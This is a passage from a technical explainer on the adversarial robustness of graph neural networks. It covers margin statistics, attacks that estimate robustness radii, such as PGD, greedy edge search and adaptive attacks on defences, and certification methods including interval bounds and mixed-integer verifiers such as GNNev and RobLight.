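A model can have a high mean margin and still have some fragile nodes. Suppose one model has a margin of 2 at each of 100 nodes, while another has a margin of 2.2 at 90 nodes and 0.2 at the other 10. Both have a mean margin of 2, but the 5th percentile, the value below which the lowest 5% of margins fall, is 2 for the first model and 0.2 for the second.

In the 2019 results, the model misclassified 40% of the attacked nodes in Cora-ML with a defence in place, even though their average margin was positive, at 0.242. The standard deviation was 0.728, so the average described few of the nodes well. Even before the attack, the mean plus one standard deviation was 1.03, above the maximum of 1 for a difference between two probabilities. The margins therefore had a long tail of low values, which a mean and standard deviation describe poorly.

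Averages can also change without any prediction changing. On large graphs, Geisler and colleagues often saw an attack raise the average cross-entropy while accuracy stayed the same, because the attack lowered the probability of the correct class for nodes that were already misclassified.

A useful summary gives the 5th, 10th and 25th percentiles alongside the median and mean. Several precautions make it easier to interpret:

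- The low percentiles need enough nodes. In a test set of 1,000 nodes, 50 lie below the 5th percentile, but in a set of 40 only two do.
- Nodes selected for their margins don't represent the test set. In the 2018 selection, half the targets came from the two extremes.
- For true-class margins, the share below zero is the error rate and belongs in the summary. For predicted-class margins, correct and incorrect predictions need separate figures, since a confident error also has a large margin.
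- Dividing a low percentile of the logit margins by their median removes the effect of a common scale. In the example above, the ratio is 1 for the first model and 0.09 for the second, and multiplying the weights by ten would change neither.

### Why generalisation bounds divide by weight norms

Learning theory uses margins to predict errors on new data, which requires a margin that doesn't depend on scale. A generalisation bound is an upper limit on a model's error rate on unseen examples, calculated from its performance on the training data. Liang and colleagues derive one for graph classification under attack. With high probability, the share of unseen graphs that an attack can make the model misclassify is at most the share of training graphs whose worst-case margin is at or below a positive threshold $\gamma$, plus a penalty. The first term depends on the low end of the margin distribution,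 not on its mean.

For a GCN with $l$ layers, the main part of the penalty is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{l^2 K (B+\epsilon)^2\,\Phi}{\gamma^2 n}}, \qquad \Phi = \prod_{j=1}^{l}\lVert W_j\rVert_2^2\;\sum_{j=1}^{l}\frac{\lVert W_j\rVert_F^2}{\lVert W_j\rVert_2^2}.$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes, $n$ is the number of training graphs, $B$ is the largest allowed length of a node's feature vector, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change the attack can make to that vector. The spectral norm $\lVert W_j\rVert_2$ is the largest factor by which the weight matrix $W_j$ can stretch a vector, and the Frobenius norm $\lVert W_j\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries.

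The margin is divided by the size of the weights because of how the proof works. The proof adds random noise to the weights, and if the noise moves every logit by much less than $\gamma$, predictions with a margin above $\gamma$ don't change. A model that tolerates a lot of noise doesn't depend on the exact values of its weights, which limits how closely it can have fitted chance patterns in the training data. But the same margin allows less relative noise when the weights are large, because large weights amplify any disturbance on its way to the output.

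Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten multiplies every margin by ten, so $\gamma$ can rise tenfold and $\gamma^2$ a hundredfold. $\Phi$ also rises a hundredfold, because the product includes the squared norm of the last layer while the sum stays the same, so the ratio of $\Phi$ to $\gamma^2$ doesn't change. In the four-node example, the weights 2 and −2 have a spectral norm of $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.83$, so the normalised margin is $1.5/2.83 = 0.53$. With weights of 20 and −20, it is $15/28.3$, also 0.53.

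The correction is less exact for message-passing networks that feed the original features into every layer. In a GCN, doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's leaves the output unchanged, so the proof can balance the layers' norms. The extra inputs prevent this, so Liang and colleagues use the largest norm of any layer instead. Multiplying only the last layer's weights by ten may then increase the weight term by more or less than the margin term, so the bound can change even though no prediction does.

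The bound improves on one by Sun and Lin (2024), in *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization Bounds for Graph Neural Network*. That bound has the same $\Phi$ for GCNs but a factor of $h\log(lh)$ in place of $K$, where $h$ is the width of the widest layer. For three layers of width 64 and two classes, the factor is about 336 instead of 2. Both results leave out constant factors, and neither paper calculates its bound for a trained model. Both bounds also assume that the training graphs are independent, so the guarantees don't extend to node classification on a single graph such as Cora, where neighbouring nodes share information.

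## Searching for the smallest change that flips a prediction

The radii in the four-node example came from simple arithmetic. A trained GNN with thousands of inputs is too complicated for that, so researchers usually estimate its robustness radius with attacks.

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the radius. If changing the features by an L2 distance of 0.9 flips the prediction, the radius is at most 0.9. For edge changes, the radius is at most one less than the number of edges changed.

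A failed attack does not prove anything about the radius, because it tries only a small share of the allowed changes. A paper in Cora could have an edge to any of the 2,707 others, so there are 2,707 ways to change one of its edges, about 3.7 million ways to change two and 3.3 billion ways to change three. An attack that tests a few thousand of these may have missed the ones that flip the prediction. To rule out a smaller change that flips it, one must check every candidate or use an exact solver such as the one by Liu and colleagues.

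### Feature changes

An attack tries to make the margin $m$ of the originally predicted class as small as possible, since a negative value means that the prediction has flipped. For real-valued features, the standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a small random change $\delta$ and repeats the step

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\left(\delta - \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_\delta m}{\lVert \nabla_\delta m\rVert_2}\right), \qquad \Pi_\epsilon(\delta) = \delta\cdot\min\left(1, \frac{\epsilon}{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}\right).$$

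The gradient $\nabla_\delta m$ measures how strongly $m$ responds to each feature. Each step moves the features a distance $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers $m$ fastest. If the total change then exceeds the budget $\epsilon$, the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ shrinks it to length $\epsilon$.

Each PGD run tests one budget, and bisection uses a series of runs to estimate the radius. It starts with a range of budgets where the attack fails at the lower end and succeeds at the upper end, then repeatedly tests the midpoint and keeps the half where this is still true. In the four-node example, $m$ equals the sum of the four features. All four have the same gradient, so PGD lowers them equally and reaches a margin of $1.5 - 2\epsilon$. Eight tests narrow the range from 0–5 to 0.742–0.762, which contains the true radius of 0.75.

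In this example, PGD finds the worst change at every budget, so both ends of the range are correct. For a real GNN, only the upper end is a bound. The search failed at the lower budget, but it might succeed there from another random start.

DeepFool and FAB, two attacks developed for image classifiers, look for the nearest flip without a fixed budget. DeepFool treats each logit as a straight-line function of the features near the current input. The distance at which class $c$ overtakes the predicted class is then

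$$\frac{f_{c^*} - f_c}{\lVert \nabla f_{c^*} - \nabla f_c \rVert_2}.$$

DeepFool moves towards the class with the smallest distance, recalculates, and repeats until the prediction flips. In the example, the formula gives $1.5/2 = 0.75$, which is exact because the logits are linear. This isn't true of a network with several layers, so a bound requires a flip confirmed by running the model, not the formula alone. FAB uses the same approximation but continues after the first flip. It moves back towards the original input, looks for a closer crossing, and repeats the search from several starting points.

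### Edge changes in the four-node example

An attack can change a feature in small steps, but it can only add or remove an edge. Suppose an attack can remove any of $v$'s three edges and link $v$ to other nodes, all of which have feature −1. (The earlier table of radii assumed a node with feature −2, so one insertion was enough to flip the prediction.) In this one-layer model, only the edges at $v$ affect its prediction.

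| Edges changed | Average $h$ | $m = 4h$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5/4 = 0.375 | 1.5 |
| Delete the link to a neighbour with feature 1 | 0.5/3 = 0.167 | 0.67 |
| Delete the link to the neighbour with feature −1.5 | 3/3 = 1 | 4 |
| Add a link to a node with feature −1 | 0.5/5 = 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Delete both links to neighbours with feature 1 | −0.5/2 = −0.25 | −1 |
| Delete one such link and add one to a node with feature −1 | −0.5/4 = −0.125 | −0.5 |
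| Add links to two nodes with feature −1 | −0.5/6 = −0.083 | −0.33 |

No single edge deletion or insertion flips the prediction, but deleting the edges to both neighbours with feature 1 does. The smallest change that flips the prediction is therefore two edges, and the radius is 1. In *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2024) define what they call node robustness by the other convention, which would give 2 here.

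### Greedy edge search

A greedy attack makes the single change that lowers the margin most, then repeats the search on the changed graph. In the table, it would first add a link to a node with feature −1, which lowers the margin to 0.4, and then delete a link to a neighbour with feature 1. This flips the prediction with the fewest possible changes, although deleting the links to both neighbours would have lowered the margin further.

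Greedy search can also overestimate the size of the smallest change. If the third neighbour's feature is −1.05 instead of −1.5 and the attachable nodes have feature −0.9, deleting both neighbours with feature 1 still flips the prediction, with a margin of −0.1. A greedy attack again starts with an insertion, because that leaves a margin of 0.84, compared with 1.27 after a deletion. The margin is still 0.05 after the second change, so the attack changes three edges when two would be enough. The three changes include both deletions, so the insertion is unnecessary. Undoing each change in turn after a successful attack would show this and reduce the estimate to two.

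Brute-force greedy search runs the model once for every possible change at every step. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) found in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* that it was usually the strongest attack on single nodes. Faster versions use a gradient to estimate the effect of every change at once. This is less accurate because a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in an edge's weight, while a real change adds or removes the whole edge. In the example, the gradient predicts that an insertion will lower the margin by 1.38 and a deletion by 0.63, but the actual reductions are 1.1 and 0.83.

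### Turning edge flips into probabilities

*Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (2019) adapted PGD to edges. The attack gives each pair of nodes a probability $p_{uw}$ that its edge will flip, so an existing edge has weight $1 - p_{uw}$ and a missing edge has weight $p_{uw}$. These weights vary continuously, so the attack can adjust the probabilities with gradient steps. The projection keeps the sum of the probabilities within the edge budget $\Delta$. Finally, the attack draws random graphs from the probabilities and keeps the most harmful one within the budget.

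Suppose the attack gives each of the two useful deletions in the example a probability of 0.8. The weighted sum of the features is $1.5 - 1.6 = -0.1$, so the model predicts class B. But no real graph has 1.6 deleted edges. Both edges are missing in 64% of the sampled graphs, and the prediction stays at class A in the other 36%. A flip on the weighted graph therefore doesn't bound the radius. The attack must also find a sampled graph that flips the prediction, which is why *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (2023) repeats the sampling many times.

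Bisection also works with edge budgets, but Zhang and colleagues argue that running a separate search for each budget and node would take too long. Their attack, MiBTack, adjusts the budget during a single search, lowering it when the current change flips the prediction and raising it otherwise. MiBTack flipped the prediction for every target node on three GNNs and four datasets. The sizes of these changes are still upper bounds on the minimum, because the search doesn't rule out smaller ones, though Zhang and colleagues describe the changes as minimal.

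*Dynamic Gradient Influencing for Viral Marketing Using Graph Neural Networks* (2024) uses less computation. It ranks all edge changes once by gradient, doubles the number it applies until the prediction flips, and then bisects to narrow down the number needed. This takes few runs of the model, but the ranking is based on the unchanged graph and does not account for how one change alters the effect of the next.

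### Large graphs

PGD stores a probability for every pair of nodes, so its memory use grows with the square of the graph's size. A full table of node pairs takes 36 MB for Cora-ML but 115 GB for arXiv, a citation graph with 169,343 papers. In their 2021 paper, Geisler and colleagues solved this problem with an attack called projected randomised block coordinate descent (PR-BCD). It works as follows:

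1. Draw a random block of node pairs and give each a flip probability of zero.
2. Take a gradient step for this block only, then project the probabilities back within the budget.
3. Keep the pairs that still have a positive probability and replace the others with new random pairs. If more than half are positive, replace the half with the lowest probabilities.
4. After a set number of rounds, stop replacing pairs and refine the remaining probabilities.
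5. Sample a graph that respects the budget.

Memory use now depends on the size of the block. Training a GCN on arXiv and attacking it took less than two minutes in total. Using less memory didn't weaken the attack on small graphs. Changing 10% of Cora-ML's edges with PR-BCD cut a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.5%, compared with 66.2% for ordinary PGD.

Geisler and colleagues also attacked single nodes, with a budget equal to a quarter of each node's edge count. PR-BCD flipped 38% of the targets on Cora-ML and 92% on arXiv, so results from small graphs may make GNNs look safer than they are. The targets again included the most and least confident predictions, so these percentages don't describe typical nodes.

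### What the attack should maximise

Cross-entropy wastes much of a shared attack budget on misclassified nodes. Lowering the true class's logit raises the cross-entropy at a rate of $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability of the true class, so the attack concentrates on the nodes with the lowest $p$. Geisler and colleagues' tanh-margin loss favours nearly tied nodes because the corresponding rate is $1 - \tanh^2(m)$, which is largest when $m$, the margin between the true class's logit and the highest other logit, is zero.

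With two classes, a node with $p = 0.05$ is already misclassified. Its rate is 0.95 under cross-entropy but 0.01 under the tanh-margin loss. A node with $p = 0.55$ is almost ready to flip, and its rates are 0.45 and 0.96. The difference is clear in the accuracy of a GCN on Cora-ML after PGD attacks, starting from 82.7%:

| Share of edges changed | Cross-entropy | Tanh margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81.5% | 79.7% |
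| 5% | 76.7% | 72.6% |
| 10% | 72.0% | 66.2% |

With 1% of edges changed, attacks using the tanh-margin loss did about two and a half times as much damage as those using cross-entropy. But when Geisler and colleagues transferred attacks from the GCN to their own defence, the Soft Median, cross-entropy attacks did slightly more damage at 5% and 10%.

If the loss ignores misclassified nodes completely, they can flip back to the correct class. Once a node flips, the edges responsible gain no more probability, while the projection keeps reducing the probability they have. The tanh-margin loss reduces this risk by continuing to push each node slightly past the point where it flips.

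Cross-entropy can mislead the search even for a single node, where there is no budget to share. Suppose one change gives three classes probabilities of 0.45, 0.44 and 0.11, and another gives 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, with the true class listed first. A search that maximises cross-entropy picks the second change because it gives the true class a lower probability, although the first almost flips the prediction. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore use the logit margin for single nodes. The tanh-margin loss is less suitable here because its gradient almost disappears when the margin is large.

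### Attacks adapted to the model

Most papers proposing GNNs that resist edge changes tested their defence with an attack computed on an ordinary GCN and then transferred to the defended model. Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 defences into categories and, before running any experiments, chose seven that covered the main strategies. They designed an attack for each one using full knowledge of how it worked. These adaptive attacks lowered measured robustness, defined as the area under a curve of accuracy against attack budget, by 40% on average. In attacks on the whole test set, almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN.

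SVD-GCN was the most extreme case. This defence replaces the graph with a simplified version that keeps only its main patterns, which removes most of the edges that ordinary attacks add. In Geisler and colleagues' tests, its accuracy on Cora-ML was 71.9% after a transferred PGD attack on 10% of the edges, compared with 66.2% for the undefended GCN. Mujkanovic and colleagues reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy to below 24% by changing 2% of the edges.

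The simplification step made the gradients too unstable to guide a search, so Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced that step during the search with an approximation that weighted each edge change by how well it would survive the simplification. They then tested the resulting graphs on the complete defence. A first working version of the attack took about three days to develop. An attack on another defence, which removes edges between papers with dissimilar words, took half an hour.

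Researchers have since extended adaptive attacks to newer models. Graph transformers, which let every node draw on every other node, often use quantities such as the length of the shortest path between two nodes. These quantities change in jumps, so PGD and PR-BCD don't work on them directly. In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024) built smooth versions of five such models for the search, each designed to give the same output as the original on any real graph. They reported the strongest of nine attacks at each budget. On two fake-news datasets, attacks that added nodes could halve a model's accuracy by changing 2% of the edges.

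Ngo and colleagues ran the largest recent comparison, with more than 453,000 experiments. They tuned every model before attacking it, but their test is less demanding because it left out attacks designed to defeat a particular defence. With one edge change per node on Cora, their six optimised attacks flipped only 7% to 8% of the predictions of GNNGuard, a defence that filters out suspicious edges. The flip rate for the ordinary GCN was about four times as high. GNNGuard was also one of the seven defences in the earlier study, where only two others kept an advantage over the GCN in some settings.

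Ngo and colleagues chose their setting because real attackers rarely know which defence they face. This is a reasonable test of security against outsiders. But the robustness radius depends on all allowed changes, including those an attacker is unlikely to find, so a low flip rate under these attacks is weak evidence of a large radius.

Mujkanovic and colleagues also published their altered graphs as a minimum test for new defences. *GPromptShield* (2026), a paper on defending pre-trained graph models, uses this collection of about 2,700 graphs with budgets of up to 15%. If any of the graphs removes a model's apparent advantage, the model isn't robust. Passing is much weaker evidence, because SVD-GCN would partly pass if the collection left out the graphs designed to attack it.

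### Signs of a failed search

Several patterns in the results suggest that an attack has missed smaller flips:

- Many radii equal the search limit, as they do at 20 in Karn and colleagues' study of circuit classifiers. If an attack finds no flip within 20 edges, the true radius may be larger or smaller than 20. Such nodes need a separate count, and an average that treats them as having a radius of 20 is not a bound in either direction.
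- The flip rate doesn't rise with the budget. A larger budget includes every smaller change, so a perfect search can never do worse with more edges. On arXiv, Ngo and colleagues used PR-BCD on a GCN and transferred the changes to GraphSAGE. With one to five edges, the flip rates were 20.7%, 24.7%, 22.0%, 24.7% and 28.0%. The small fall may be chance, but another attack, SGA, flipped 40.7% with one edge and 71.3% with five, so PR-BCD had missed many flips.
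- The results change with random restarts. If ten starts find flips of between two and six edges, the bound comes from the two-edge flip, and more starts might find a smaller one. Mujkanovic and colleagues needed restarts against one defence because PGD sometimes got stuck.
- The attack's loss improves but the predictions don't change. In some of Geisler and colleagues' runs, accuracy fell at first and then recovered almost completely while the cross-entropy kept rising.
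- A crude attack does better than a sophisticated one. Ngo and colleagues included a simple method that chooses edges by node degree and features, without gradients. It had the highest flip rate in 19 of 45 test-time comparisons on defended models.
- The attack fails even with a very large budget. Mujkanovic and colleagues flipped almost every target node with at most twice as many changes as it had edges. Failure at that level usually points to a problem with the search, unless the model ignores the edges. On the Chameleon graph, GNNGuard removed every existing edge, and no attack flipped a single prediction.

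Some precautions can hide these signs. Mujkanovic and colleagues count a successful small attack as a success at every larger budget. This gives a better bound, but it also means the flip rate never falls as the budget grows. The uncorrected results for each attack and restart are therefore worth keeping alongside the best ones.

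## Proving that no small change flips a prediction

When an attack fails, a better search might still have found a flip. A certificate proves that no allowed change flips the prediction, which gives a lower bound on the robustness radius.

### The worst-case margin

Most certificates are based on the worst-case margin, the smallest margin of the originally predicted class over all changes within a budget $\Delta$:

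$$m^*(G,\Delta) = \min_{G'\,:\,d(G,G')\le\Delta}\left(f_{c^*}(G') - \max_{c\neq c^*} f_c(G')\right).$$

If this number is positive, the predicted class has the largest logit in every allowed graph, so no change within the budget flips the prediction. In the four-node example, the worst-case margin for feature changes is $1.5 - 2\Delta$, which reaches zero at the radius of 0.75. For edge deletions, it is 0.67 with a budget of one and −1 with a budget of two or three. Deleting all three edges would raise the margin to 4, but a budget of three also allows the two deletions that flip the prediction.

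Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, split this calculation by rival class. They look for the smallest value of $f_{c^*} - f_c$ for each rival $c$ separately, and the smallest of the results is the worst-case margin. A model with seven classes needs six searches. A proven positive lower bound on the worst-case margin is enough for a certificate, so the exact value isn't necessary.

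### Why the exact problem is hard

Lu and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete for edge changes by turning subset sum, another NP-complete problem, into a question about a GNN. Subset sum is the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target.

For the numbers 3, 5, 8 and 9 and the target 12, node $v$ gets one neighbour with each number as its feature, plus a fifth neighbour with feature −12. An attacker may delete up to four of the five edges. A two-layer GNN gives class 1 a constant logit of 0.5 and gives class 2 the absolute value of the sum of the neighbours' features. The sum is initially 13, so the model predicts class 2. The prediction flips only if the remaining features add up to zero, which requires deleting the edges to the neighbours with features 5 and 8, leaving 3 + 9 − 12 = 0.

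A greedy attack misses this flip. It first deletes the neighbour with feature 9, which lowers the sum to 4, and then the one with feature 3 or 5, which leaves a sum of 1 or −1. Every further deletion moves the sum away from zero. Any subset-sum problem can be written in this form, so a certification method that was fast in every case would also solve every subset-sum problem quickly, which no known method does.

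Deciding whether a small change can flip a prediction is NP-complete. Proving that none can is coNP-complete, which is just as hard in the worst case. A single run of the model confirms a flip once one is found, but no comparably short check of robustness is known for all cases.

Certification methods therefore give up either precision or speed. Incomplete methods quickly compute a lower bound on the worst-case margin, but they give no answer when the bound is negative. Exact verifiers always reach an answer if they have enough time, which on larger problems they often don't. (Certificates based on random noise work differently and hold only with high probability.)

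### Interval bound propagation

The simplest incomplete method replaces every number inside the GNN with a range that is guaranteed to contain it. For a GNN that adds up its neighbours' vectors, and where some edges may change, it works as follows:

1. Start with the input features. If only edges can change, the lower and upper limits of each feature both equal its actual value.
2. At each node, add up the limits of the neighbours whose edges are fixed. For each uncertain edge, add the neighbour's upper limit to the upper total only if it is positive, and its lower limit to the lower total only if it is negative.
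3. Multiply by the layer's weights. For the new upper limit, combine positive weights with upper limits and negative weights with lower limits. For the new lower limit, do the reverse.
4. Apply the non-linear function to both limits, and repeat from step 2 for the next layer.
5. Compare the logits. If the lower limit of the predicted class is above the upper limit of every other class, the prediction is certified.

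Step 2 can be written as

$$\overline{s}_v = \sum_{u\in N_{\text{fixed}}(v)} \overline{h}_u + \sum_{u\in N_{\text{unc}}(v)} \max(\overline{h}_u, 0), \qquad \underline{s}_v = \sum_{u\in N_{\text{fixed}}(v)} \underline{h}_u + \sum_{u\in N_{\text{unc}}(v)} \min(\underline{h}_u, 0),$$

where bars above and below mark upper and lower limits.

Suppose the model in the four-node example adds up the four features instead of averaging them, so that $h = 1 + 1 + 1 - 1.5 = 1.5$, and that any or all of the three edges at $v$ may be deleted. Then $h$ is at most $1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3$ and at least $1 + 0 + 0 - 1.5 = -0.5$. The logit of class A, $2h$, lies between −1 and 6, and the logit of class B, $-2h$, lies between −6 and 1. These ranges overlap, so they give no certificate.

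A budget narrows the ranges. If only one edge can be deleted, the sum can fall by at most 1, from 1.5 to 0.5. The logit of A is then at least 1 and the logit of B at most −1, so the prediction is certified for one deletion. With a budget of two, the lower limit of the sum is −0.5 again and certification fails. This time the prediction can actually flip, if the links to both neighbours with feature 1 are deleted.

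Averages are harder to bound because each deletion or insertion also changes the number of terms. Liu and colleagues try every split of the budget between deletions and insertions, and keep the most extreme result. In their worked example with a budget of one, this narrowed the range of a mean from [−1.67, 3.33] to [0.5, 3.25].

### Where the ranges become too wide

The ranges are exact in the one-layer example, but they are often too wide in larger models. One reason is that the method can apply the full budget at several nodes at once. Suppose $v$ has two neighbours, each of which has two neighbours of its own with feature 1, and every layer adds up the neighbours' values. The final value at $v$ is 4, and a single deletion can lower it to 2 at most. But the propagation allows one deletion at every node, so each neighbour's value can fall to 1 and $v$ can also lose a neighbour, which gives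 a lower limit of 1. If the prediction flips only when the final value falls below 1.5, it is robust to one deletion, but this method can't prove it.

Using separate ranges also discards the connection between features of the same node. Suppose an uncertain neighbour has two features, both equal to 1, and the next layer subtracts the second sum from the first. The neighbour contributes 0 whether or not the edge exists. But each sum ranges from 0 to 1, so the computed range of their difference is −1 to 1. Lu and colleagues avoid this by applying the weights before adding up the neighbours, which makes the contribution $1 - 1 = 0$. This works for sums and means but not for maxima, where the order of the two operations affects the result.

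### Convex relaxation for binary features

Zügner and Günnemann developed the first certificates for GNNs. These cover changes to binary features, such as the words in a paper, and limit the number of changes with a global budget $Q$ for the whole neighbourhood and a local budget for each node. The method starts from interval bounds, then tracks how each value depends on the others.

The difficulty is the non-linear function $\max(x, 0)$, known as a ReLU. If its input $x$ lies between a negative number $R$ and a positive number $S$, Zügner and Günnemann allow its output $y$ to take any value that satisfies

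$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y \le \frac{S\,(x - R)}{S - R}.$$

With $R = -1$ and $S = 3$, for example, an input of 0 can produce any output from 0 to 0.75, although the true output is 0. The extra freedom can only lower the minimum, so the result is still a valid lower bound on the worst-case margin. All the constraints are now linear, and fast methods exist for minimising a linear function under linear constraints.

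They also let each feature take any value between 0 and 1, which would mean adding a fraction of a word. They prove that this loses no precision, because the relaxed problem always has an optimal solution in which every feature is 0 or 1.

Working with the dual, the corresponding maximisation problem, saves time because every allowed solution gives a valid lower bound. A ready-made solution is nearly as good as an optimised one. On Cora-ML, using it lowered the largest certified budget by an average of only 0.54 feature changes, compared with an average budget of about 16. The dual can also be used to find a specific, potentially harmful change. If applying this change flips the real GNN's prediction, that proves the prediction is not robust.

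These are the results for a GCN with one hidden layer and a budget of 12 feature changes:

| Dataset | Certified, ordinary training | Certified, robust training | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 54% | 91% | 83% | 83% |
| Citeseer | 17% | 76% | 67% | 68% |
| PubMed | 15% | 63% | 86% | 86% |

The accuracies are for nodes without training labels. Twelve changes are a larger intervention on PubMed, which has 500 word features, than on Cora-ML, which has 2,879. With ordinary training, the method also found flips for about a quarter of the nodes on Cora-ML and two thirds on Citeseer. About a fifth of the nodes on Cora-ML and a sixth on Citeseer had neither a certificate nor a known flip. This share never exceeded 30% for any dataset or budget.

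Robust training adds a penalty whenever the lower bound on a node's worst-case margin is below a target of about 2.2 for labelled nodes and 0.4 for unlabelled nodes. The average worst-case margin fell during ordinary training, even though the usual loss decreases as margins on the unchanged graph grow.

### PageRank certificates for edges

Bojchevski and Günnemann created the first certificates for edge changes in the same year, for models based on PageRank. In these models, a neural network computes class scores for each node from that node's features alone. The weights for the PageRank average then come from a random walk that keeps returning to the target node $v$. The margin between classes $a$ and $b$ at node $v$ is

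$$m_{a,b}(v) = \sum_u \pi_v(u)\,\left(H_{u,a} - H_{u,b}\right),$$

where $\pi_v(u)$ is the weight of node $u$ and $H_{u,a}$ is its score for class $a$. Changing edges affects only the weights. The worst case is therefore the graph on which the walk collects the lowest average score difference.

With local budgets only, an algorithm called policy iteration finds this graph exactly:

1. Start with any allowed set of edge changes.
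2. Calculate how much score difference a walk collects on average from each starting node.
3. At each node, select the changes within its local budget that would lower this amount most.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the selection stays the same.

The resulting graph is the worst case for every target node at once, so each pair of classes needs only one run. Cora-ML has seven classes, so at most 49 runs give exact worst-case margins for all 2,995 papers. A run took a few seconds even when 10,000 edges could be changed.

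A global budget makes the problem NP-hard, because a change at one node leaves fewer for the others. Bojchevski and Günnemann therefore use a linear relaxation, which gives only a lower bound, so some predictions remain unresolved.

The experiments also kept a spanning tree fixed, a set of edges that connects every node to every other. In Cora-ML, such a tree has 2,994 edges, more than a third of the total. The certificates don't cover deleting those edges, so the certified shares may be higher than they would be if every edge could be deleted. The method also doesn't apply to ordinary GCNs, because they have non-linear layers between the rounds of message passing.

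### Exact verification by mixed-integer programming

Exact verifiers for message-passing GNNs translate the question into a mixed-integer program, a set of equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. GNNev, the tool by Liu and colleagues, uses the following parts:

- Each edge that may change has a variable that is 1 if it changes and 0 if it doesn't. The sum of these variables can't exceed the budget.
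- Each node has a variable for every feature in every layer, with equations that reproduce the GNN's calculation. A neighbour's contribution is zero if its edge is absent.
- A final condition requires some other class to have a logit at least as large as that of the predicted class.

A general-purpose solver then looks for values that satisfy all the conditions. Any values it finds describe a graph on which the prediction flips or ties. If it proves that none exist, the prediction is robust. Such solvers split the problem into cases and discard those that the interval bounds on the variables rule out, so tighter bounds mean less work.

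Liu and colleagues build on SCIP-MPNN, a tool that Hojny and colleagues published in 2024. SCIP-MPNN handles only GNNs with sum aggregation, and for node classification it covers only deletions. To save time, it checks just one rival class, the next one in the dataset's numbering. In a model with seven classes, a prediction that passes could still flip to any of the five unchecked classes.

Lu and colleagues tested four-layer GNNs on Cora, allowing up to ten deletions. About 84% of the solved cases were robust against one rival class, but only 63% were robust against all six. A certificate against a single rival is therefore not a lower bound on the robustness radius.

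GNNev covers sum, mean and maximum aggregation, changes to both features and edges, and all rival classes. Its main improvement is to solve the problem in stages. It begins with the last layer alone and uses interval bounds for that layer's inputs. If no values within these loose bounds can flip the prediction, the prediction is robust and the solver stops. Otherwise, it adds the equations for the previous layer and tries again. This saves time because each earlier layer involves many more nodes. The final stage contains the complete GNN, so the answer is exact.

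Liu and colleagues compared the tools on three-layer GNNs with sum aggregation, allowing deletions only and 300 seconds per prediction. For a fair comparison, GNNev also checked a single rival class. The table shows the share of cases each tool solved, whether the answer was robust or not:

| Dataset | Tool | 1 deletion | 10 deletions | 50 deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | SCIP-MPNN | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
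| Cora | GNNev | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CiteSeer | SCIP-MPNN | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| CiteSeer | GNNev | 100% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| MUTAG | SCIP-MPNN | 100% | 37.2% | 52.1% |
| MUTAG | GNNev | 100% | 72.3% | 72.3% |
| ENZYMES | SCIP-MPNN | 95.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| ENZYMES | GNNev | 100% | 35.0% | 90.7% |

MUTAG and ENZYMES are collections of small biochemical graphs. Predictions for a whole graph are harder to verify because every node affects the result. With a budget of 50 deletions, GNNev solved 544 of the 600 ENZYMES cases, but only two of these predictions were robust. Flips are easy to find with such a large budget, which explains why the share of solved cases rose again.

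Edge insertions remain difficult to certify. For the node classification datasets, Liu and colleagues allowed only one randomly chosen new edge into each node, giving 2,708 candidates on Cora out of millions of possible edges. The certificates cover only those candidates.

The tool can also test specific changes. In a fraud-detection dataset from Amazon, one feature is the length of a user's name, and letting it vary between 1 and 10 flipped 29.1% of the sampled predictions of a GNN with mean aggregation. Anyone can change a username, so these flips are more worrying than many that require new edges.

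### RobLight's search

Lu and colleagues' tool, RobLight, does without a general-purpose solver. It searches through the possible graphs itself, using a fast test that they call a partial oracle. The test takes a graph in which some edges are still undecided, together with the remaining budget, and gives one of three answers:

- A flip exists. The test runs the GNN with all undecided edges left as they were in the original graph. If the prediction differs, it has found a flip.
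- No flip exists. Interval bound propagation proves this for every way of deciding the remaining edges.
- Unknown. Neither check gives an answer.

If the answer is unknown, RobLight picks an undecided edge and considers two cases. In the first it changes the edge, which uses one unit of the budget, and in the second it leaves the edge as it was. The search is depth-first, so RobLight finishes the first case before starting the second.

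The four-node example with sum aggregation and a budget of one deletion takes three tests:

1. With all three edges undecided, the original graph gives class A, and $h$ lies between −0.5 and 3. The answer is unknown.
2. RobLight deletes the link to a neighbour with feature 1. The budget is used up, so only one graph remains. It has $h = 0.5$ and class A, so there is no flip.
3. RobLight keeps that link instead. Now $h$ lies between 0.5 and 3, so there is no flip here either, and the prediction is robust.

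With a budget of two, the second test would leave one deletion available. Using it on the other neighbour with feature 1 gives $h = -0.5$ and flips the prediction.

In the worst case, the number of tests doubles with every additional edge that may change, but in practice it grew much more slowly. At the average growth rate on Cora, 30 edges would take about 500 tests, compared with about two billion for a full search. RobLight also stores earlier results and recalculates only the nodes that an edge affects. Deciding the edges closest to the target first was particularly helpful. Without this rule, the average time on Cora rose from 0.002 to 0.048 seconds, counting only cases that every version of the tool could solve.

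Using the budget to tighten the interval bounds made almost no difference in these tests, probably because the budget was ten and the average paper in Cora has only two incoming links. A budget tightens the bound on the sum at a node only if the budget is smaller than the number of edges that may change there.

### Results on four-layer models

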